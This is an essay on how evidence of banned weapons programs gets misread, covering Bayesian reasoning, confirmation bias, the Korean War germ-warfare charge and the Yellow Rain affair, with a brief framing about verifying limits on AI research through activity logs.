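# Misread Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programs and Its Lessons for Verifying Limits on AI Research

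## How evidence of a banned program can be misread

Arms control agreements forbid certain weapons, or certain uses of them, and the governments that join usually monitor one another for breaches. This monitoring can lead to two kinds of error. A false accusation is a finding or public charge of violation against a party that was complying with the rule it was accused of breaking, even if it was breaking a different one. A missed violation is a real breach that the monitoring party fails to detect or recognize.

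In the two best-documented disputes over such accusations, the United States was the accuser. One is the Yellow Rain charge of the 1980s, that the Soviet Union and its allies were using poisons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The other is the case against Iraq before the 2003 invasion, in which a purchase of aluminum tubes played a large part.

The problem now arises for artificial intelligence as well. Some proposals for limiting AI research would have inspectors read activity logs, which record what AI agents and computing jobs did, to judge what the work was for. Many log entries would look the same in permitted and prohibited research, and inspectors would have to decide while governments pressed them for an answer.

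### Three questions that accusers merge

Suppose an inspector at a vaccine plant finds a large steel fermenter, a vessel for growing bacteria. The inspector can record its volume and fittings, and an engineer can confirm that it could grow either a vaccine strain or anthrax. Determining what the plant's managers intend to do with it requires other evidence, such as orders, budgets, the customer's identity, or the presence of equipment that only a weapons maker would need.

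The fermenter is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses. Iraq's aluminum tubes raised the same difficulty, since they might have been used for rockets or for uranium centrifuges. Accusers tend to treat the three questions as one, often through their choice of words. An official who speaks of a "germ-warfare fermenter" implies an answer to all three, though the inspector may have checked only the first. Showing that a plant could make a weapon is weak evidence that it does, because nearly every legitimate vaccine plant could too.

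### What a piece of evidence is worth

Probability theory offers an exact way of stating how far a piece of evidence should move an accuser. It needs two quantities. The base rate is how common violations are among comparable cases before anyone considers the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the party is violating, divided by how probable it is if the party is complying. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then:

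posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% equals odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

In an invented example, 5% of the states in a group are secretly breaking a ban. An intelligence service receives a report that one of the states has made suspicious purchases. Such reports turn up for 80% of violators and 20% of compliant states, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The report raises the odds of a violation from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

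Among 1,000 such states, 50 are violators, and 40 of them produce the report. Of the 950 compliant states, 190 produce it too. An accuser who charged every state with a report against it would be right 40 times and wrong 190 times, so the probability that an accused state is guilty is about 17%. The 80% is the share of violators that produce the report, and it would equal the probability of guilt only if half of all the states were cheating.

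A second report of equal strength, if it is independent, multiplies the odds by 4 again and brings the probability to about 46%. The reports are independent if, among violators and among compliant states taken separately, the first report does not change the chance of the second. If the second report only repeats the first source through another channel, it would have arrived whether or not the state was guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

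| Evidence received | Odds of violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| The same report again, from the same source | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| A second, independent report | 16 to 19 | about 46% |

Real reports are often only partly independent. Two defectors who spent months in the same refugee camp have probably heard each other's stories, so the second defector's account strengthens the evidence, but by less than a factor of 4.

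In the same example, an accuser who waits for two independent reports will accuse 32 violators and 38 compliant states. False accusations fall from 190 to 38, but missed violations rise from 10 to 18. A stricter standard of proof reduces false accusations but increases missed violations, and only better evidence reduces both.

The base rate is the weak point in this calculation. Nobody has a census of secret weapons programs, and a government will reasonably say that it is judging a particular rival with a particular record, not a state drawn at random. The same single report moves an accuser who starts at 5% to 17%, and one who starts at 50% to 80%. Both have used the rule correctly, so two governments can disagree honestly over identical evidence, and it helps if each states its starting point. A government that uses the rival's record to set its starting point cannot count that record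 again as new evidence.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

If a piece of evidence is just as probable under compliance as under violation, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change the estimated odds of a violation. A hundred such items are no more informative than none, even though a case with a hundred supporting facts feels stronger than a case with two.

Psychologists call evidence diagnostic when it separates one explanation from its rivals. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, reported that people often consider only how well an observation fits the explanation they favor, not how well it fits the alternative. Richards Heuer made the same point for intelligence officers in articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, later collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). His example was a high temperature,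 which is good evidence that a patient is sick but poor evidence of which illness the patient has.

Heuer's remedy, from the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, the analyst asks whether it is consistent with each explanation, then strikes out the items that fit them all. The analyst should usually prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. Supporting evidence counts for much less, because an analyst can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable explanation.

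The table should also include the absence of evidence. In the invented example, 20% of violators and 80% of compliant states produce no report, so the absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 1.3%. Heuer rightly warned analysts not to dismiss the possibility that an opponent is hiding something merely because they see no signs of it, since a good deception leaves none that are easy to find. But if a skilled violator and an innocent state would both show nothing, then finding nothing does not help distinguish them, so it is not evidence of skilled concealment.

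### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh and interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes. Nickerson stressed that the term refers mainly to something people do without noticing. Unlike a prosecutor who knowingly assembles one side of a case, a biased analyst thinks she is weighing the evidence fairly.

The bias appears even when people have no stake in the answer. Nickerson described a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tested only triplets that fit that guess. If the true rule was any three numbers of increasing size, every test came back positive, and they had no reason to drop the wrong guess. They could have found the error by testing a triplet that broke their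 guessed rule, such as 3, 5, 7.

The same habit can also lead analysts to miss a warning. In an essay that accompanies Bruce (2016) in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA, described the agency's failure to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. The analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, so they mistook the mobilization for exercises or defensive moves. Their supervisor later recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign, then saw it and decided to wait for another, and were still waiting when the war began. Davis thought experts might be more prone to this error than newcomers because they have more to unlearn.

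### Misreading, fabrication and the Korean War charge

In the cases so far, the accusers believed their own claims. Some accusers invent their evidence, and outsiders can find it hard to tell fabrication from honest error. The charge that the United States used germ weapons in the Korean War seems to have involved both.

On February 22, 1952, North Korea's foreign minister claimed that American aircraft had been dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China joined in, and its claims grew quickly. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) lists among them 955 alleged sorties over Northeast China in about a month and 804 alleged attacks on 70 North Korean cities and counties. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, so it was accused of breaking a rule that most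 of the world accepted more than of breaking a treaty.

Wu Zhili directed the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea. A Chinese journal published his memoir, *The Bacteriological War of 1952 is a False Alarm* (Wu, 1997), after his death. According to the memoir, the alarm began on January 29, 1952, when an army unit reported fleas, flies and spider-like insects on the snow after American planes had passed over. Wu's laboratory found no disease-causing bacteria on them. The "fleas" later turned out to be springtails, tiny creatures that naturally appear on winter snow.

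The Chinese leadership had reasons to suspect a biological attack. Japan had used plague-carrying fleas against China in the Second World War, and newspapers were reporting that Shiro Ishii, who had led that program, had come to Korea on the Americans' behalf. Headquarters then ordered every unit to report anything similar, and within two months it received close to a thousand reports of dead rats, snakes, leaves and fish. Units under such an order will send in reports whether there is an attack or not, so the later reports added very little to the evidence. Some of the "insect containers" were canisters the Americans used to drop leaflets.

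Bacteria from the springtails were shaped like plague bacteria, which fits either an attack or a harmless look-alike. But they tested positive on a standard stain, and plague bacteria test negative, so they were not plague. Wu also found nobody who had fallen ill or died suspiciously, and noted that midwinter, when insects barely move, was a poor season for such an attack. An entomologist sent from China agreed that it was a false alarm.

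By then the leadership was committed. When Wu gave his findings to Peng Dehuai, the Chinese commander, Peng accused him of speaking for the enemy, and Wu prepared himself for execution. Instead he kept his post and helped supply the missing evidence. An assistant fetched two tubes of plague culture from Shenyang, in Northeast China. Two lieutenants had found fleas in a thatched hut, where fleas commonly live, and Wu's people persuaded one of the lieutenants to tell foreign scientists that the fleas had been lying in the open.

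Soviet records also describe fabrication on the North Korean side. In *Memorandum from L.P. Beria to G.M. Malenkov*, the security chief Beria (1953) told his colleagues that Soviet advisers had described two simulated "regions of infection". On May 2 the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) approved a message telling Mao Zedong that the "accusations against the Americans were fictitious." Chinese critics object that the documents made public in 1998 were copies and came out of the power struggle after Stalin's death. Both points are true, as Leitenberg concedes, and Beria did have a motive to embarrass his rivals. But Wu dated his memoir September 1997, months before those documents appeared. If the date is right, the two accounts are nearly independent.

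Wu and Leitenberg disagree more sharply about how the affair began. Wu insisted that the leadership at first sincerely believed the attack was real. Leitenberg allows for at most a week or so of honest alarm and suspects a plan from the outset, partly because a Hungarian journalist heard that Chinese soldiers had laid packets of insects in the snow. He also stresses an early telegram in which, according to the English translation of the memoir, the Central Committee told Wu that the enemy had not carried out germ warfare. The Chinese text is better read as "even if the enemy had not", which makes the telegram far less of an admission. Leitenberg may still be right, but the evidence about the opening weeks seems to fit either account.

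Some writers still hold that the charge was true. An essay in CounterPunch (2021) bases its case on Chinese and North Korean communications that US military intelligence intercepted during the war. If those messages show that units sincerely reported attacks, they are evidence against a hoax staged from the first day. They are weak evidence that Americans dropped anything, because an army under orders to report insects would have sent them anyway. Leitenberg's evidence on what the United States possessed counts against the charge. The only biological agent it had produced by the end of the war was wheat rust, a crop disease that neither China nor North Korea ever mentioned. Its first agent for use against people was not ready until late 1954.

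Nickerson thought it was hard in practice to tell deliberate from unwitting selection of evidence, and Wu's story suggests that the same people can move from one to the other within weeks. The difference matters to a monitoring body because the odds rule can correct an accuser who has honestly misjudged some springtails, but it doesn't help against plague cultures from Shenyang unless someone other than the accuser controls the samples. China and North Korea turned down the World Health Organization and the Red Cross, and instead received a commission under the British biochemist Joseph Needham, which endorsed the charge. According to Leitenberg, its members did no field investigation and took their hosts' evidence on faith.

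## The Yellow Rain charge, 1975 to 1982

During the Korean War, China and North Korea said that American aircraft were spreading disease. A generation later, the United States began to hear reports that communist aircraft were dropping poison on villages in Southeast Asia. By the end of 1982 it had formally accused the Soviet Union, based on these reports, of breaking two treaties. The name "yellow rain" came from the refugees. In August 1979 a Hmong soldier used it to describe a poisonous spray to the journalist Stanley Karnow.

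### The war and the first reports

The Hmong live in the highlands of Laos, Vietnam, Thailand and southern China. From 1960 the CIA secretly recruited and supplied a mostly Hmong army in Laos to fight the North Vietnamese and their Laotian allies, the Pathet Lao. The communists won in 1975. The Hmong commander, Vang Pao, fled to the United States, but part of his army fought on around Phu Bia, the highest mountain in Laos, until the Pathet Lao took the stronghold in 1978. By 1983, tens of thousands of Hmong had crossed the Mekong into Thailand, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). Meselson and Robinson were leading critics of the American charge and drew on telegrams that the US government declassified from 1986 onward.

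The Vietnamese army invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's murderous communist regime. Khmer Rouge soldiers withdrew toward the Thai border, where they fought the Vietnamese and also a smaller anticommunist movement, the Khmer People's National Liberation Front. The Khmer Rouge and the Front both reported gas attacks. The Khmer Rouge had begun making the claim by radio in the autumn of 1978, and American analysts at first suspected propaganda.

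*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) dates the older stories from Laos to the summer of 1975, when relief workers in the Thai camps began passing them to Western embassies. On September 2, 1978, the American embassy in Bangkok sent Washington what seems to have been its first telegram on the subject. Three newly arrived Hmong had told embassy staff that they had seen people die from gas, which small aircraft delivered as rocket smoke or as a blue or yellow spray. The staff warned Washington to treat this as "raw information rather than confirmed fact."

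### The 1979 interviews

In June 1979 a Foreign Service officer from Washington and a consular official interviewed 22 Hmong refugees through interpreters. Nineteen described a yellowish agent, and two handed over vegetation with yellow spots about three millimeters across.

A US Army medical team followed at the end of September. The doctors were ready to take blood and skin samples, but these are of little use if taken more than six to eight weeks after exposure. The latest reported attack had been in May, so they took no samples and relied on interviews. *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (Haig, 1982) reports that the team interviewed 40 men, two women and a 12-year-old girl; other accounts give somewhat lower totals.

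The team's interpreters, most of them hired from among the refugees, screened the volunteers and passed on only those who said they had seen or suffered an attack. Colonel Charles Lewis, who led the team, told Congress that December that it had tried to be selective in this way and had used a prepared questionnaire to achieve "conformity in our results." The first question, about the refugee's health before "this incident," and a later one, "Where were you when it happened?", made sense only if the refugee knew of an incident.

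The screening had a reasonable motive, since firsthand testimony is better than hearsay. But it also excluded people who could have contradicted the story, such as a neighbor who was in the same village that week and saw nothing. Like the Chinese army's order to report insects in Korea, this rule was bound to produce accounts of attacks, so their number is almost worthless as evidence. Matching details could still have been useful evidence if the witnesses had not already discussed their accounts with each other, but that was hard to establish. According to Tucker, nearly all the accounts came from two camps, Ban Vinai and Nong Khai, run by former officers of Vang Pao's army, and many refugees saw cooperating with the interviewers as a way to win asylum.

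The doctors came home convinced that chemical agents had been used. They thought the symptoms pointed to a nerve agent, a riot-control agent and some unidentified compound or mixture. By that winter the Carter administration considered its evidence firm enough to confront Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union, and all three denied the reports. In April 1980, American analysts' confidence still varied by country. They judged the use of lethal agents almost certain in Laos, less certain in Cambodia, and about an even chance in Afghanistan, which Soviet troops had invaded in December 1979. In August the State Department gave UN members a 125-page collection of reports, and in December the General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to open an investigation.

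### Matching symptoms to a poison

American laboratories eventually tested about 50 samples for known chemical warfare agents and found none. This was only weak evidence against the charge, because sarin and many other agents disappear within hours, and the refugees had walked for weeks before they could hand anything over. But by then the analysts had decided that someone had used poison, and they took the negative results as a reason to look for a more unusual poison.

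In late 1980 they searched five years of reports for patterns in the symptoms and noticed a combination of skin irritation, dizziness, nausea, bloody vomiting and diarrhea, and internal bleeding. According to Tucker, it was Army toxicologist Sharon Watson who noticed, in July 1981, that this combination closely resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, the toxins of certain molds that grow on grain. Haig dated the first suspicion to the previous autumn.

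There were reasons to take the idea seriously. Trichothecenes burn and blister the skin, damage the lining of the gut, and suppress the blood cells that fight infection and stop bleeding. In 1944, they killed more than a tenth of the population of the Soviet Union's Orenburg district, where people had eaten grain that spent the winter under snow. Soviet scientists had therefore studied these poisons for decades, some at institutes that American intelligence linked to weapons research.

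Haig later published the comparison as a table, with a row for each symptom and a column for each of seven candidates: trichothecenes, nerve agents, riot-control agents and four other types of chemical weapon. Of the reported attacks in Laos, 71% involved vomiting, 53% diarrhea and 52% bleeding. The trichothecene column had a mark for almost every symptom.

The layout resembles the one Heuer recommended for testing competing explanations, but every column stood for a weapon. As Meselson and Robinson objected, Haig's analysts included no column for natural illness, smoke inhalation or blast injuries, all of which were common among people fleeing a war. Vomiting and diarrhea may favor trichothecenes over a nerve agent, but they do little to distinguish trichothecene poisoning from dysentery. Where an account did not fit, the analysts could suppose that the attackers had used a different agent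 or a mixture, so hardly any set of symptoms could have counted against the charge.

### One leaf and a speech in Berlin

The toxin theory at least made a prediction that a laboratory could check. In March 1981 a Thai army officer had given the American embassy some vegetation from a part of Cambodia where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reconstructed the sample's history from declassified papers. The soldiers had become sick after drinking the water and after passing through an area with a strange, perfume-like smell. They had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. Henry Wilde, the State Department's regional medical officer, examined patients and blamed chronic malaria or other natural disease, possibly with battle fatigue. Haig's report instead cited examinations of the dead, which described unusual damage to the gut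 lining. A note that accompanied the leaf and stem sample recorded mold on it, which complicated the search for mold toxins.

The Army arranged for Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, to test the sample without knowing where it came from. He also received a similar clean leaf and one to which the Army had added T-2, one of the most toxic trichothecenes. The suspect sample contained the trichothecenes nivalenol (109 parts per million), deoxynivalenol (59.1) and T-2 (3.15). He found none in the clean leaf and 35 parts per million of T-2 in the spiked one. Mirocha judged that this mixture could not have arisen naturally at these levels.

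This was a good test of whether the laboratory could tell a contaminated leaf from a clean one, but finding out whether the toxins occurred naturally along the Cambodian border required samples from many places where nobody had reported an attack.

On August 17 Watson reported the finding to the other intelligence agencies in a secret message. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, who headed the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, asked her to prepare the message for public release. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised" without confirming tests, but relented when they heard that the news would come out anyway. On September 3 Burt advised Secretary of State Alexander Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment, with the aim of "securing the maximum impact from this issue." On September 13, in West Berlin, Haig announced that the United States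 had physical evidence of three poisons "not indigenous to the region." According to Robinson and colleagues, the physical evidence at that point was the analysis of this one sample.

Nine control samples from near the Cambodian site, including soil, water, corn and rice, reached the Army's medical intelligence agency on September 20, a week after the speech. Mirocha found no trichothecenes in them. This supported Haig's claim only modestly, because if one in ten such samples from the area naturally contained the toxins, nine samples taken at random would all test negative about 39% of the time.

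More positive results followed that autumn. The highest T-2 level the Minnesota laboratory reported for any sample from an alleged attack came from a yellow powder. A Hmong villager said he had scraped it off a rock near Phu Bia after a twin-engine plane sprayed the area on March 13, 1981. Haig's report gave the level as 150 parts per million; later accounts give 143, with 27 parts per million of a related toxin.

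Even so, 143 parts per million is only about one part in 7,000. Tucker puts a lethal oral dose at 35 milligrams, so a man would have had to swallow roughly 245 grams of the powder to receive one. Officials could point out that seven months had passed before the sample went to Minnesota and that the weather might have diluted the toxin. They believed it also worked through the skin and lungs.

### What Haig charged

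In February 1982, the US intelligence agencies set out their case in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment on an urgent question. The estimate, *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1982), concluded that the Soviets had developed the toxins and supplied either the toxins or the know-how to Laos and Vietnam, calling this "the one hypothesis that best fits all the evidence." The analysts conceded that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role, but found the case "thoroughly convincing." They also reexamined the Yemeni civil war of the 1960s and decided that trichothecenes were the best explanation for gas attacks there too.

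Haig sent essentially the public version to Congress and the United Nations on March 22. The next morning, Beecher (1982) reported in the *Boston Globe* that the United States had accused the Soviet Union of waging genocide with chemical and toxin weapons.

The legal charge rested on two agreements. The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits even possessing toxin weapons. No treaty yet prohibited stockpiles of ordinary chemical weapons such as nerve gas. Because Haig said the weapon was a toxin, he could accuse the Soviet Union of making and supplying a banned weapon as well as taking part in its use.

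| Country | Reported attacks | Reported deaths | Attacks with separate support, by Haig's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laos, 1975–81 | 261 | 6,504 | no figure |
| Cambodia, 1978–81 | 124 | 981 | 28 |
| Afghanistan, 1979–81 | 47 | 3,042 | 24 |

Including those of early 1982, the incidents in Southeast Asia totaled roughly 400. Most of the death tolls were estimates by refugees or fighters. A single report accounted for 2,000 of the Afghan deaths, and Haig warned that it might have merged several incidents.

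He drew on six kinds of sources: victims and eyewitnesses; doctors, relief workers and journalists who had questioned them; people who had taken part in attacks or watched the preparations; laboratory results; published documents; and intelligence gathered by technical means, which he mostly kept secret.

### The case as its makers saw it

American officials believed they had evidence beyond the refugees' accounts. A Lao pilot who defected in 1979 said he had flown missions against the Hmong with two kinds of rocket. One exploded on impact. The other burst in the air and gave off colored smoke, which Lao staff officers told him was poisonous. His commander warned him to fire the smoke rockets from higher than usual and to keep the missions secret, and a doctor examined him after the flights. He never saw what was inside the warheads, and armies do use smoke rockets to mark targets. But medical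 checks and orders to fire from higher up are less likely with marker rockets than with gas, so if he was telling the truth, his account was stronger evidence than another refugee interview.

Several other Lao defectors said Soviet advisers were present when crews loaded chemical rockets onto aircraft. In Afghanistan, a Dutch journalist filmed a helicopter dropping canisters that gave off a yellow cloud, and he later developed blisters. Soviet commanders there had sent home 5,000 troops and "nonessential" equipment but kept their chemical defense battalions. Soviet divisions normally included these battalions, so their presence alone proved little, but the decision to keep them was more suspicious.

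Haig's analysts also compared the alleged attacks with intelligence on military operations. For Cambodia, he claimed that there had been military activity at the time and place of every reported incident. This made a strong impression, but its value as evidence depends on how often troops were also active where nobody reported gas. Along a border full of guerrillas and patrols, that was probably very often. In Laos, most reports concerned villages with no obvious fighting nearby, but Haig treated the lack of fighting as corroboration too, saying it supported the pilot's claim that the aim was to exterminate the Hmong.

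He was careful in places. His analysts distrusted Khmer Rouge claims and looked for sources outside any propaganda campaign. His technical annex described the blood results from Cambodia as tentative. Two men's blood possibly contained a trace of a T-2 breakdown product, and blood counts showed no statistically significant difference between the alleged victims and four controls. His main conclusions were much less cautious. He wrote that there was "now no doubt" that chemical attacks had killed people in all three countries. For Afghanistan, the assessment in April 1980 had been an even chance, and he acknowledged that no sample from there had yet identified an agent. He also found no evidence for any alternative explanation, but his example of an alternative, that Vietnam might have made the toxins without Soviet help, still assumed that there was a weapon.

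Supporters also made a moral argument. An opinion article, *Yellow Rain* (1983), compared the dismissal of refugee testimony with the disbelief that met the first stories from Nazi-occupied Europe. It also argued that the accounts were especially convincing because refugees usually gave them only when a doctor asked directly about their symptoms. This eases the worry that the refugees had come to spread propaganda, but it is less reassuring about whether leading questions shaped their answers.

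Douglas Feith, who served in the Reagan administration, later gave a more careful defense. He told Tucker that the evidence may not have been enough to "convict," but that waiting for conclusive proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. In intelligence, he said, "the world is not a courtroom," and a government that always demands proof beyond reasonable doubt lets violators go unpunished. If people may be dying, even a moderate probability of attacks justifies speaking up, demanding access and pressing the suspected government to stop. But it doesn't justify hiding the uncertainty. Haig could have made the same demands in Berlin while saying that he had one unconfirmed laboratory result and many unchecked stories.

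### Allies, the United Nations and the elephant-grass reply

Tucker lists fourteen countries that made their own inquiries. The British government told the House of Lords in June 1982 that it believed chemical weapons, "probably including mycotoxins," had been used in Southeast Asia. Mycotoxins are poisons made by molds, and they include the trichothecenes. Canada and France also publicly endorsed the charge, though France did not do so until 1983. Australia was openly skeptical. Most of the others kept quiet, which Tucker attributes to unease about Washington's confrontational stance and fear of damaging arms control.

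The UN investigators, led by an Egyptian general, could not get into Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan. They interviewed refugees in Thailand in November 1981 and reported the next month that they could reach no conclusion. The General Assembly gave them another year. In their final report in December 1982, they wrote that they could not call the allegations proven but could not ignore indirect signs of "the possible use of some sort of toxic chemical substance" in certain cases.

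Refusing access to foreign inspectors looked bad. A guilty government would certainly have refused, but an innocent one might also have refused if it was fighting a brutal counterinsurgency and had other things to hide. By refusing, the three governments lost their best chance to clear themselves.

The Soviet Union weakened its own case with its explanation of the toxins. Soviet officials claimed that the United States had stripped large areas of Vietnam with herbicides and napalm during the war and then seeded them with elephant grass. They said that toxin-producing molds had flourished on the grass and that the wind had carried the spores into Laos and Cambodia. Scientists called the theory far-fetched, and in Washington it looked like the invention of a guilty party. By trying to explain the toxins, Soviet officials also conceded the American laboratory finding, which nobody outside the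 United States had yet confirmed.

The Soviet Union's poor explanation, which involved elephant grass, was weaker evidence of guilt than it seemed. A government that had supplied poison might have invented the story, but so might one that didn't know what the yellow spots were and blamed the Americans out of habit. Washington did have good reason to distrust Soviet denials in general, because the Soviet Union was secretly running a huge germ-weapons program at the time.

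### The charge of November 1982

George Shultz replaced Haig as secretary of state in the summer and published an update in November. In *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*, Shultz (1982) told Congress and all UN members that the attacks had continued in Laos and Cambodia through at least June and in Afghanistan into October. He reported trichothecenes in 16 of 33 alleged victims and in five of six environmental samples. Tests had also found the toxins on a Soviet gas mask from Afghanistan, so he extended the toxin charge to Soviet forces there.

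In March Haig's experts had thought it unlikely that the toxins could be found in blood more than a day or two after exposure. The Minnesota laboratory was now reporting them in the blood of people who said they had been exposed weeks earlier. The discrepancy could mean that the body kept trichothecenes longer than anyone had thought, or that something was wrong with the tests or with the people's accounts. Shultz cited animal research to support the first explanation.

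He also noted that refugees described different symptoms in men, women, children and animals, and that many had not bled. He suggested that the attackers might be using other agents or weaker doses. But he expressed no doubt about the yellow material itself: "We now know that the yellow rain contains trichothecene toxins." At the report's press briefing on November 29, an Army chemist mentioned publicly for the first time that the samples also contained pollen.

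## Testing the Yellow Rain evidence, 1982 to the present

Scientists had already found the pollen that the Army chemist mentioned in November 1982. In January, two months before Haig sent his report to Congress, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defense laboratory, examined some yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American laboratories had held similar samples since 1979 without identifying their main ingredient. Scientists in Australia, Thailand and Canada soon made the same discovery independently, and the Army's laboratory in Maryland confirmed it. By Meselson and Robinson's count, scientists put at least 100 yellow samples from alleged attacks under the microscope, and every one consisted mainly of pollen.

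### The "clever mixture"

Robinson and colleagues pointed out that the pollen concentration was thousands of times too high, and varied too little between samples, to be explained by stray pollen from the air. Nobody who believed yellow rain was a Soviet poison had predicted this finding.

On November 30, the day after the chemist spoke, two government analysts offered an explanation for the pollen. Gary Crocker of the State Department said it was the kind that honeybees collect and the right size to stay in the body. Watson, who had proposed the toxin theory, said the agent poisoned people through the skin while it was wet, and that once it dried, people would kick up pollen dust that carried the toxins into their lungs. She called it a "very clever, clever mixture." The following week an American diplomat told a UN committee that there was good evidence of "commercially-produced pollen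 as a carrier."

It is reasonable to revise a theory to fit a new fact if someone then tests the revision. This revision was easy to test, because a weapon that works as dust has to turn into dust. The dried spots showed no tendency to do so, but the officials kept the theory. Asked why every sample contained pollen, John Hawes, a senior State Department official, replied, "I have no idea how the Soviets produce this stuff." On that view, no laboratory finding about the yellow spots could have counted against the charge.

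### From pollen to bees

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, studied the samples under an electron microscope in early 1983. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Both findings would be very surprising if a Soviet factory had made the material in bulk.

That April Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, helped convene a workshop of 35 specialists, including Crocker. By the end it seemed clear that bees were involved, but not how they were involved. A botanist at the meeting suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley concluded from the description that the spots were bee feces.

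Yellow rain closely matched bee droppings. In *Origin of Yellow Rain*, Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983) reported that spots from an alleged attack in Laos averaged 3.2 millimeters across, compared with 3.3 millimeters for droppings of one Asian honeybee species. They found occasional bee hairs in both. Later tests showed that the pollen grains in yellow rain were empty shells, as they are after a bee digests their contents. A manufactured poison would therefore have had to include pollen collected in Southeast Asia and already digested by bees.

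But the refugees had described a shower, and entomologists did not know whether tropical honeybees ever defecated together. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee expert Pongthep Akratanakul went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they saw great numbers of bees leave their nests, fly almost too high to see, and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots on an acre or more within minutes. A US government team watched similar flights in April, and one shower fell on its doctor and Hmong interpreter. Akratanakul told the team that in his years of work he had never noticed such deposits before the controversy.

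Biologists later found a likely reason for the flights. Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes a 1989 study in which a Canadian and a Malaysian scientist weighed hundreds of bees before and after they flew. The bees lost 20% of their weight, mostly on hot days, and losing it seems to help them keep their larvae cool. In *Pollen and Spores in Yellow Rain from Lucknow, Northern India* (2018), Bera, Tripathi and colleagues found that the pollen in yellow spots varied across the city with the local vegetation.

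### The Chinese scare of 1976

Western investigators learned in late 1983 that Chinese scientists had already traced a very similar case to bees. In August and September 1976, sticky drops fell in many parts of Jiangsu Province, in showers that lasted a few minutes, and the drops dried into yellow spots. Villagers called it "yellow rain." Some said that aircraft had sprayed poison, and they were afraid to eat or drink anything it might have touched. Scientists from Nanjing University found no sign of illness. Under a microscope, they saw pollen from local plants, and they concluded that bees had produced the drops. They published their findings in 1977, four years before Haig's speech in Berlin.

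The people of Jiangsu were not seeking asylum, and no foreign officials had come to ask them about gas. Their reaction shows that people can mistake bee droppings for poison from the air without prompting. This makes it much more likely that the refugees would have reported yellow poison even if there had been no weapon, so their reports are weaker evidence of one.

Even earlier, in 1964, Cambodia complained to the UN Security Council that American and South Vietnamese planes were spraying its villages with a lethal yellow powder. In a 1986 letter to Scientific American, Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues suggested that this powder could also have been bee feces.

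However, nobody in Jiangsu fell ill, while many Hmong did, and many died. Bee droppings explain what fell from the sky, but not the illnesses or the toxins the Minnesota laboratory had reported.

### Other laboratories look for the toxins

After the Berlin speech, the Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory in Maryland spent about a year developing a reliable test for trichothecenes. It then tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found the toxins in none, according to figures the Army gave the Senate in 1992. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 samples of blood or urine. A Swedish defense laboratory found none in about 50 more, and the French defense laboratory also found none.

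In *Chemical warfare evidence unconvincing*, Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1985) noted that Mirocha in Minnesota and Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, had reported toxins in all six environmental samples, while the Army had found none in 60. Rosen, Mirocha and two colleagues had argued that the Army's negative results supported their case by suggesting that the toxins did not occur naturally in the region. But the Army's samples came from places where refugees had reported attacks, so the negative results counted against the charge of toxin attacks.

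The best comparison used a single sample, the Phu Bia powder in which Mirocha had reported 143 parts per million of T-2. The Army and Porton Down each tested a portion with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any T-2.

Contamination in Mirocha's laboratory may explain how he detected toxins that were not there. The laboratory had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled them in substantial amounts. Traces left on glassware or instruments can contaminate later samples, and some of the reported levels were only a few parts per billion. The Army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. None of this proves that contamination occurred. The clean leaf in the Army's first blind trial had tested negative, so any contamination must have been intermittent. Mirocha never accepted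 the explanation. "I am confident that we found what we said we found," he told Hillmer and Yang in 2014 for their commentary.

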